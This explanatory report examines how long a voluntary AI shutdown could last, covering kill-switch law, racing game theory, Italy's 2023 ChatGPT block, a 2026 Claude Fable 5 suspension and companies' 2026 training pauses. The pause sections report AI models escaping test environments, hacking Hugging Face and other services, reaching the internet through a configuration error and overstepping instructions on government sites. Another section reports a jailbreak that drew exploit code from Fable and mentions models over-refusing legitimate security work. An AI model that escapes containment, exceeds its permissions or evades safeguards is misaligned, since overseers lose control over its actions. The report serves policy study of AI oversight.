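# How long a voluntary AI shutdown could last: pressure to restart and defection by other states

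## What would be switched off, and how a shutdown could end early

In a voluntary AI shutdown, one government, or several together, would switch off AI systems that people already use and keep them off for months or years. No country has done this. Governments have blocked single products, companies have paused some of their own work, and researchers have drafted treaties under which states would stop building more powerful systems. How long a shutdown would last depends on how badly people at home want AI to resume the work it had been doing, and on what other countries do in the meantime.

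### Why a society would choose to stop

Most arguments for switching AI off start from loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from that year's International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A shutdown makes sense only where people can still regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, call such events "bounded" loss of control if they do great damage and are hard but possible to contain. They set the lower limit at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, by adjusting for inflation a threshold that US Homeland Security had used for cyberattacks of national importance.

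Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which means cutting the system off from data centres, networks or power, and neutralisation, which means getting rid of the threat itself. A government that relaxes containment before the threat is neutralised will face the same threat again. If the trouble is an accident, such as many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can supervise, disconnecting them may be enough and a quick restart may do no harm. But a system that works against its operators could leave dormant copies on other machines and start again when the restrictions are lifted. The necessary length of a shutdown therefore depends on the threat, and there is no reason to expect it to match the length that is politically possible. The harshest measures on Gruetzemacher's scale, which include cutting off electricity, would themselves endanger lives.

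A society could also stop before anything of the sort happens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, regards human extinction as the likely result of building superhuman AI soon. The *Summary* of its governance research describes a "warning shot", an AI disaster that governments recognise as a sign of worse to come. It adds that governments might decide not to wait for one, since there may be no warning. There had been plenty of lesser warnings by December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described unauthorised cyberattacks by the most advanced models, and reported that advocacy groups, technical experts and some industry leaders were urging Congress to intervene.

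A government that voluntarily shuts down its AI data centres can also restart them, because it still has the chips, the model files and the engineers. It therefore has to keep deciding whether to continue the shutdown. If a war had destroyed the data centres, the government could not bring them back just by changing its mind.

In the United States much of that decision lies with companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the BBC that most AI laboratories have ways to shut down their own systems, according to The Indian Express's *AI kill switch* (2026). *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the power to an escaped system fast enough. If the firms did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting grid power might also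 not be enough, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The government does have other powers. In June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to disable its newest models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee.

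### Switching AI off, or only ceasing to build it

People use "stopping AI" to mean either a shutdown or a development halt. A shutdown switches off systems already in use, so the work they do stops or returns to people. A development halt stops the training of more capable AI while existing systems keep running; a "pause" is a halt that is meant to end. A shutdown reduces output from the first day, because invoices, code or customer calls no longer get done in the usual way. Under a halt, people keep the tools they already have but lose the growth that better tools would have brought, a real loss that is difficult to identify.

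The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the distinction a precise form. An AI laboratory divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. A halt takes away only the research into stronger models. In Gan's model the danger at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, dF/dt is the speed at which it rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Under a halt dF/dt is zero and the training term disappears, but h(F) remains, and shrinks only as safety research adds to S. Gan has the two terms contribute equally over a full-speed run of development. That is an assumption,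 with no measurement behind it, but the structure of the equation is enough to show the difficulty: if the dangerous model is one that customers are already using, a halt leaves it running.

Even so, most proposals are for halts. The long moratorium in MIRI's summary would probably still allow many AI activities, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine. The longer paper behind that summary, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), defines its "Halt" as a stop to both the development and the deployment of frontier systems, so it combines a development halt with a partial shutdown. Barnett and Scher think the research needed before a safe restart could take decades.

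The preference has a practical basis. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on earlier work on arms control to argue that states can limit a technology most easily when inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and it has not yet spread through the economy. AI in general meets both conditions poorly. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, meets them better, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI work and nobody depends on it yet. By the same reasoning, a treaty switching off AI in use would be much harder to agree on and verify than a treaty against building the next model.

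A shutdown would have to reach AI systems in many places. Thierry Poibeau, an AI specialist at France's national research centre CNRS, told AFP that no single person controls AI as a whole, in a story carried by tv3.lt as *Mokslininkai įspėja*. Mondaq notes that nearly all AI currently runs in third-party data centres, which an operator can disconnect, whereas models on local devices are harder to reach. A shutdown would therefore mean turning off the large hosted models first and then debating what to do about the rest. The AI Kill Switch Act might not reach a dangerous model still inside the laboratory, because it covers systems that companies offer to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

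### How much work now runs on AI

The available figures for 2026 measure AI use. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) both cite a Census question on which the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large firms are further along. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found in August that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. AI laboratories are the extreme case. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, though this is the company's own count of its product's work.

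None of this measures how much a shutdown would reduce output. A firm counts as a user whether it drafts its newsletters with AI or runs its logistics on it. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of firms reported some effect on operating profit, no more than the year before, which suggests that much of the use is shallow, or at least recent. Without Claude, Anthropic's software output would fall by less than 80%, since its engineers would write some of the missing code by hand and decide they didn't need some of the rest. The loss depends on substitution, the replacement of a lost input with something else, which economists had to estimate for Germany's gas supply in 2022.

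Firms would also find it harder to substitute for AI in a shutdown than in the outages they have already experienced. When one model goes down, a customer can move to a rival's. Darren Guccione of the security firm Keeper Security said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that large companies can afford to spread their work over many models, while smaller ones tend to rely on the same few. In a general shutdown, large companies would lose that protection too, leaving only people and older software to do the work.

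Whether an organisation still has a workable alternative to an AI system depends partly on preparation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still have no such alternative. Independent fallback systems, staff who remember how to do the job, and a tested changeover procedure make an interruption less disruptive. Without them, the same shutdown becomes more disruptive each year because skills fade, even if the share of firms using AI stays flat.

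### Pressure at home, competition from abroad

A shutdown could end early because of restart pressure, meaning demands from users, firms, voters or officials to end it because it harms them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an analysis of how safety controls fail, lists reasons why people who could take AI offline might refuse. Their organisation earns money from it, essential services run on it, powerful investors want their returns, or they have staked their own reputations on it. These are reasons for refusing to shut AI down, but most would still apply after a shutdown and would grow stronger as losses mounted. Reputation might instead discourage a restart, because a government that had told the public AI was too dangerous to leave on would have to justify turning it on again after three months.

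Voters could push to prolong a shutdown or to end it early. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the American midterm elections in which more than half of respondents said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This suggests that people care about the subject, but it is weak evidence of how long they would tolerate a shutdown, since they answered before anything had been switched off.

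The other way a shutdown could end early is through competition from states that keep going. Such a state may be a holdout, which never joined the halt, or a defector, which joined but breaks the agreement, openly or in secret, while others comply. Gan writes that a country restraining itself alone is exposed to a rival's progress, and that even when both gain from restraint, each still has a reason to advance secretly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pressure inside economies and institutions, where those who resist handing work to AI eventually lose their place to those who don't. A country doesn't go bankrupt the way a firm does, so the displacement would presumably be slower and show up as lost markets or a weaker army.

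In politics, financial pressure at home and concern about foreign rivals will usually arise together. According to AP, President Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the AI industry because he considers it critical for global competition and an engine of the American stock market. An industry that wanted its revenue back would have good reason to cite competition with China too.

### Two games between rivals

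Whether competition ends a halt depends on what each side wants most. If two states each choose between stopping and advancing, there are four possible outcomes, and game theory has names for the different ways a state might rank them.

| One state's ranking | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It advances, the other stops | Both stop |
| Second | Both stop | It advances, the other stops |
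| Third | Both advance | Both advance |
| Worst | It stops, the other advances | It stops, the other advances |

The two rankings differ only in their top two lines, but that difference determines whether a joint stop can sustain itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to advance whatever the other does, so both advance and end up with an outcome they like less than a joint stop. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to stop if the other stops, and to advance only if the other advances. A joint stop can then sustain itself once both sides believe in it, but so can a joint race.

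*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who want their country to race towards human-level AI are wrong to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, because they overrate the prize, underrate the risks of haste, and make the opponent more likely to race too. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further and argues that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then building it invites a pre-emptive attack, risks losing control of the system, and gives a few people at home power over everyone else. A state that understood this would not want to build it even if it had no competitors.

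That paper gives the example of a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections brought the 20% below 10%, the government would stop. Even imperfect inspections could do this, without changing what the government wants.

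*The Manhattan Trap* assumes a very high level of danger, and this is where the disagreement really lies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) works out how bad a catastrophe must look before the leading state prefers to stop alongside a rival that has stopped. If winning the race is worth 1, the condition is

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))L / (1 − s) − 1

Here C is how bad the state considers a catastrophe, W is what it loses by coming second, L is its chance of losing when both sides behave alike, B is how much racing alone raises its odds of winning, and s is the chance that a race ends safely. A state that is far ahead has a small L and can stop with little to lose, while one that believes its rival is close behind would have to fear catastrophe much more before it stopped.

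States might even be in neither game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both race do better in each round than two who both take care. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and in it the players gain nothing by agreeing to take care. Mutual care gives both players a better overall result only if the accumulated risk can rise above about 13%.

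This makes a long shutdown fragile even if no state cheats. A state that stopped out of fear may, after two years without incident, come to think the risk was small, and its ranking of the outcomes then shifts from the trust dilemma towards one of the others. A shutdown is more exposed to this than a development halt, because "both stop" is less attractive when it means giving up AI that people already use.

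### What the available cases can test

Brief cut-offs, such as Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023, most closely resemble a shutdown. Real users lost a system they were using, so these cases can show how quickly people object and what they turn to instead. But they were too short to show how people would react after six months, and other models stayed available throughout. The AI companies' pauses of 2026 were mostly development halts, and firms chose them for themselves. They therefore provide evidence about firms' willingness to risk falling behind competitors, but hardly any about how long customers would tolerate losing access.

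Evidence on long losses across a whole economy has to come from outside AI. Germany's loss of Russian gas, Japan's idle reactors after the Fukushima accident and the Covid restrictions all lasted long enough to show whether pressure to restart would build. But none of them involved a race with other states. Japan, for example, did not fall behind in a contest for decisive power by leaving its reactors off. The bans on nuclear tests, germ weapons and the ozone-destroying gas CFC-11 were all violated, so they provide good evidence on defection and how long it can stay hidden. They reveal less about pressure to restart, because the public had little reason to demand the banned things back. Formal models can track pressure to restart and defection over the same period, but they rely on assumed numbers. The treaty drafts show which of these problems their drafters foresaw.

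## Two short AI cut-offs: ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

On Friday 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a block on ChatGPT, then four months old. The block took effect the next day. The Garante held that OpenAI, the American company that made ChatGPT, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train the system, and it opened an investigation under European data protection law. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Italians went about four weeks without the official service, though some found ways around the block much sooner.

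Programmers were quick to complain. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, cite a post of 2 April that described ChatGPT as an essential part of developers' daily routine, and a warning that Italian developers and businesses would fall behind in a fast-moving field. So pressure to restart and worry about foreign competitors both appeared early, even though hardly anyone had used the product for more than a few months.

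### What happened to programmers' output

Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University in Australia, used the block as a natural experiment. GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code, keeps a time-stamped record of every action on its public projects. The economists compared how Italian users' activity changed after the block with how activity changed over the same days in neighbouring countries that still had ChatGPT. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter.

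Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) while Italy's block on ChatGPT was still in force. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Their data covered just over 8,000 users, about 1,800 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France.

The 50% drop applies only to releases, meaning finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only to users who had listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader counts of the same users' activity showed no significant change, and users without an affiliation showed no significant change on any measure. The effect on releases was gone from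 5 April. Programmers can easily put off a release for a day or two, so some of the missing releases may only have been delayed, although the data show no later surge to make up for them.

The 2024 paper replaces the first version and reaches a different result. It covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison group. It compares the four working days from 3 to 6 April with the same weekdays a week earlier. Its main measure is whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. It counts users who opened their accounts in 2017 or later as less experienced programmers.

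| Users | What they did on a given day | Average share of users | Change in Italy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any productive work | 23.1% | +0.62 (not significant) |
| All | Closed an issue | 1.4% | −0.45 |
| Newer accounts | Any productive work | 23.4% | +1.93 (borderline) |
| Newer accounts | Closed an issue | 0.9% | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Older accounts | Any productive work | 22.9% | −0.79 (not significant) |
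| Older accounts | Closed an issue | 2.0% | −0.77 (borderline) |

"Borderline" here means significant only at the 10% level. The only clear decline was in closing issues (reported bugs or items on a project's to-do list), which Italians became about a third less likely to do. Overall output did not fall measurably. The 95% confidence interval allows for a drop of about 4% in the share of users doing productive work, but not much more.

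Less experienced programmers seem to have done better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be productive in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the code they submitted. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in early 2023 often wrote code with faults that beginners couldn't spot, citing a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. They also allow that it may simply have been a distraction. Experienced programmers may have done worse without it. Compared with foreigners working on the same project, experienced Italians were about 20% less likely to contribute on a given day, though only one of three measures of output showed this clearly.

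These results are a poor guide to the effects of a shutdown now. In 2023 a programmer might ask ChatGPT for help with a function, but by May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. We can't infer much about a firm that has handed over most of its programming from a beginner who got more done without a tool that was wrong half the time.

### How Italians got around the block

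The easiest way back to ChatGPT was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, and guides soon appeared online. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale of search interest than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated they would have been without the block. Over the whole working week, they were about 21 points higher on average. Searches don't measure actual use, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Ordinary connections to Tor barely changed, but connections through its unlisted entry points, which are harder for a website to recognise and refuse, rose by about 9%.

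Many employers forbid such tools on office machines, so evasion was probably more common at home. Italians could also get help from AI without any evasion, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available, as did Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The study therefore measured the effect of losing one product that people could replace with others or recover with a little effort. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their estimates as a lower bound for this reason.

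The study covers only part of the four-week cut-off. Its comparison ends on 6 April, before the Easter holiday, so it does not show whether Italian programmers minded the loss more or less by the end of the month.

### Fable 5, from launch to return

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strict safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Anthropic's models to find and fix software weaknesses.

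Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

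Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written the letter, which took effect immediately. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before transferring either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world (News Times, 2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so that evening it turned both models off for everyone, including American customers.

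Talks began at once, and Anthropic sent people to Washington. Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5*, which carried a CNBC report, said that the co-founder Tom Brown took over the negotiations from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration disliked. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer.

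Fable 5 came back slightly more restricted. Anthropic had trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the safeguards before the controls were lifted.

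The danger may have been small. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones and a Chinese one, could reproduce the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but its claim is consistent with the government's decision to accept one added filter as a sufficient fix. In Gruetzemacher's terms, containment took a few hours and neutralisation less than three weeks, but nobody could promise that pace if the AI were working against its operators.

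Fable's users were without it for 19 days, from the evening of 12 June to 1 July, but reports differ on how long the cut-off lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gave two weeks, which fits only the American organisations that got Mythos back on 26 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* gave 18 days, which is correct for the export controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, said the restrictions had begun about three weeks earlier.

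Some reports gave the wrong return date. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 API Is Back* reported that the model returned on 19 June, but Tech Jacks Solutions elsewhere withdrew a claim of a return on 18 June and confirmed that both models were still offline on 22 June. This section uses Anthropic's dates, which also appear in a notice about the episode that the company wrote for Claude. Willison (2026) reproduced the notice in August.

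### Who wanted the models back

Anthropic was the first to object, within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to comply but called the order a misunderstanding and argued that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It added that, by that standard, every leading developer would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a process set out in law.

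Security professionals followed on Sunday 14 June, two days into the suspension, with an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the directive. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the letter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reported more than 50 signatories, and the number later passed 100. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that the restriction makes cyberattacks harder to stop because defenders have to obey it and attackers don't.

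This argument would be awkward for any government that had shut AI down for safety. The security experts asked for the model back on the grounds that the cut-off was itself dangerous, not that it was inconvenient or reduced their income. A claim of that kind appeals to the same voters and officials who supported the shutdown. The strength of the claim depends on whether attackers have an equivalent system. In June 2026 it was at least plausible, because Anthropic had found that other public models could do what the Amazon report described. It would be much weaker if every country had switched off its large models and inspectors could confirm this.

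Congress was more hesitant. CyberScoop reported that members who spoke on Tuesday 16 June were sceptical of the order, but some wanted more information before judging it. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions and no demand to restore the models. They wanted to know the legal basis for the order, the evidence of danger, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide whether the models returned, by what criteria and when. They also said that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on advanced AI. One of the four, Ted Lieu, sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, so even a legislator who wants the government to have the power to shut AI down was asking within a week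 how this suspension would end.

Technology executives and investors pointed to China, where developers were releasing open models (which anyone can download and run) that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reported warnings that the freeze gave these developers time to catch up. The freeze lasted less than three weeks, which is little time to catch up, and it did not stop Anthropic from working on its next model. The warning makes more sense as a worry that customers might choose a Chinese supplier if access to American models could be cut off suddenly.

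On 4 August, a month after Fable's return, five Democratic senators supported restrictions on dangerous models but argued that secret, case-by-case decisions would drive companies and allied governments towards Chinese AI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the suspension. This is thin evidence that any customers left, because a share price reflects investors' expectations and other news may also have moved it.

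Politicians abroad reacted within days. By 15 June, the suspension had revived debates in India and Europe about dependence on foreign technology (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026, *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*). *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described panic among politicians who saw that Washington could cut off their countries' access. Public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands spoke of access to the best models as critical infrastructure (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Anthropic had already given 200 institutions in 15 countries, some of them foreign, access to an earlier restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to test for vulnerabilities (Al Jazeera, 2026, *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances*).

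These governments mostly wanted AI of their own. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reported that American allies had concluded they needed to develop the capability themselves. If they act on this, a later American shutdown would leave more countries running advanced AI, which each would have built so that Washington could not turn it off. Imposing a shutdown on allies without warning gives them a reason to become holdouts, though agreeing on it with them in advance might avoid this reaction.

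It is hard to tell whether any of this pressure shortened the suspension. The department approved the partial return of Mythos on 26 June, the date by which the House members had asked for an answer, but nothing else links the two events. In his letter approving the partial return, Lutnick cited "appropriate safeguards". In a post announcing the end of the controls, he wrote of aligning the government and of strengthening "America’s leadership in AI" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Both motives may have been real. The order was easy to withdraw because it rested on a narrow technical complaint, so the government could point to a repaired flaw and didn't have to admit that it had given in to anyone.

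Italy's block had ended in much the same way. In both cases an authority stopped a company from offering a product, and the company had a strong reason to find out what the authority wanted and do it. In a voluntary shutdown, there may be no defined fault for anyone to fix. Unless the government had set conditions for a restart beforehand, the argument over what counts as safe enough would begin only once losses were mounting. Orders like these are also weak evidence of how firmly people stand by their own decisions. The pauses that AI companies chose for themselves in 2026 are a more direct test.

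### What customers used instead

Anthropic left all its other models running. In *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, the developer site devtake told programmers to switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6 and to keep a second company's model ready in future. After Fable 5 returned, Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that firms consider open models that they can own, or avoid the newest models altogether. This advice doesn't show how many people followed it. Anthropic's two statements and the two letters from members of Congress give no figures for lost output or for customers who moved to another model. There is no study of the Fable suspension comparable to the GitHub study of Italy.

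The loss was probably small for most users, because Fable had been on sale for only three days. On 13 June they could do the same work with the same models as on 8 June. Hardly anyone had had time to build a product around Fable or come to depend on it. Customers also had some reason to expect it back soon. In mid-June, prediction markets put the chance of a return by 1 July at between 58% and 67%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. A firm that expects to wait two weeks will use an older model and postpone the difficult jobs. If it expected to wait a year, it would have to hire people or cancel projects, which would give it much more reason to lobby for a restart.

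The fast reaction to such a small loss suggests that something other than its size drove the reaction. Italian programmers complained about losing a tool they used every day. Most of the objections to the Fable order were that it might lead to further suspensions without notice, leave attackers with better tools than defenders, or drive customers to China. Such objections can arise before output falls, so a government planning a long shutdown should expect them in the first week.

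The Italian block was also easier to evade, because it depended on where users appeared to be, and a VPN could change that. Anthropic turned Fable off on the machines that ran it, so a VPN could not restore access. A government that controls the data centres can therefore enforce a shutdown far better than Italy enforced its block, though users can still turn to models hosted abroad or downloaded beforehand. The senators' letter describes one such switch, although the Fable order did not cause it. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July 2026, the victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of the necessary requests.

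## The AI companies' own pauses in 2026

The July break-in also led OpenAI to stop some of its own work. During a test, its models had escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and four other services. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted training or testing more than once, though no government ordered them to. Most of these halts were partial, and customers could still use the companies' products.

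### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. A model in RL may run code and use other software, so it can do damage long before its release.

OpenAI had another reason for caution besides the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its then-unreleased model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked out better safeguards.

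The companies described their summer halts in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) covers the scope of OpenAI's September halt, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers its end.

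| Company and period | What stopped | What kept running | Trigger | Condition for restarting | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research use of its strongest models where they could run code or reach the internet | Customer products | Hugging Face attack | A check of each job | Job by job |
| OpenAI, July–August | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Other research, customer products | The attack, then early evidence about Astra | Stronger research environments, wider monitoring | After two weeks |
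| OpenAI, until late August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | The same | Tested safeguards, more evidence that models behave as intended | 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Customer products | Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests | Better isolation, live monitoring | By 31 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL tasks | Lower-risk training, customer products | The same | An automatic monitor; manual review of some tasks | Mostly by 31 August |
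| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Customer products | A model in training got around internet restrictions | Confidence in additional safeguards | 1 October |

That summer, OpenAI also paused an internal trial of a model trained to work on one task for a long time. The company explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had given some staff access to the model, then paused that access when the model failed in ways the company's usual tests had not caught.

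Reports differ on what caused the September pause and when it began. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an AP story, linked it to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, and dated the decision to Friday 25 September. OpenAI later blamed a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company counted 11 days between the pause and the restart, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start on 20 September, perhaps because OpenAI counted from the day it stopped the run in which the model had reached the internet.

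During those days OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training. It did not announce this until 23 October, more than three weeks after the restart. A rival that had paused in response could have kept waiting all that time without knowing that OpenAI had resumed.

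Anthropic's longest halt came last. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend) were not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up for some of the lost time (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*).

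### How much delay a company will accept

Customers had nothing to complain about, and lawmakers and technical experts were urging the companies to slow down. Any pressure to resume would have come from rivals who might be catching up and from investors waiting for new models.

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost is permanent, because monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The time lost on the next model probably cost more, but OpenAI has not given a figure.

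There are some signs of competitive pressure. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk RL tasks for "several weeks", so its pause was almost certainly under way, or had only just ended, when it commented on OpenAI's. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's pause was broader, but Anthropic may have seen an advantage in being known as the company that didn't need to stop.

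A waiting period that Anthropic announced in November supports the same conclusion. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the gap to investors' demands and the fear of falling behind. That is plausible, because a longer wait puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to wait too. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the period later, so the 14 days could also be a cautious first trial.

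Anthropic's share price is weaker evidence of how investors reacted to the delay than it seems. The company listed its shares on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the largest sum ever for a new listing. The following week the shares fell below their $83 offer price. UNN mentions this alongside the delay, but the fall came before Amodei's announcement, so it probably wasn't a reaction to the delay. Shareholders were, however, already losing money when he announced it.

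In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported. A model that is ready for release can bring in money at once, whereas a training run may pay off months later or not at all. Halting the rollout is therefore better evidence than any of OpenAI's training pauses that the company would accept a loss. The loss was still limited, because customers had only just begun to receive Astra itself.

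Anthropic had also put safety ahead of new products before any of the summer's incidents. In April it froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had met them by early summer.

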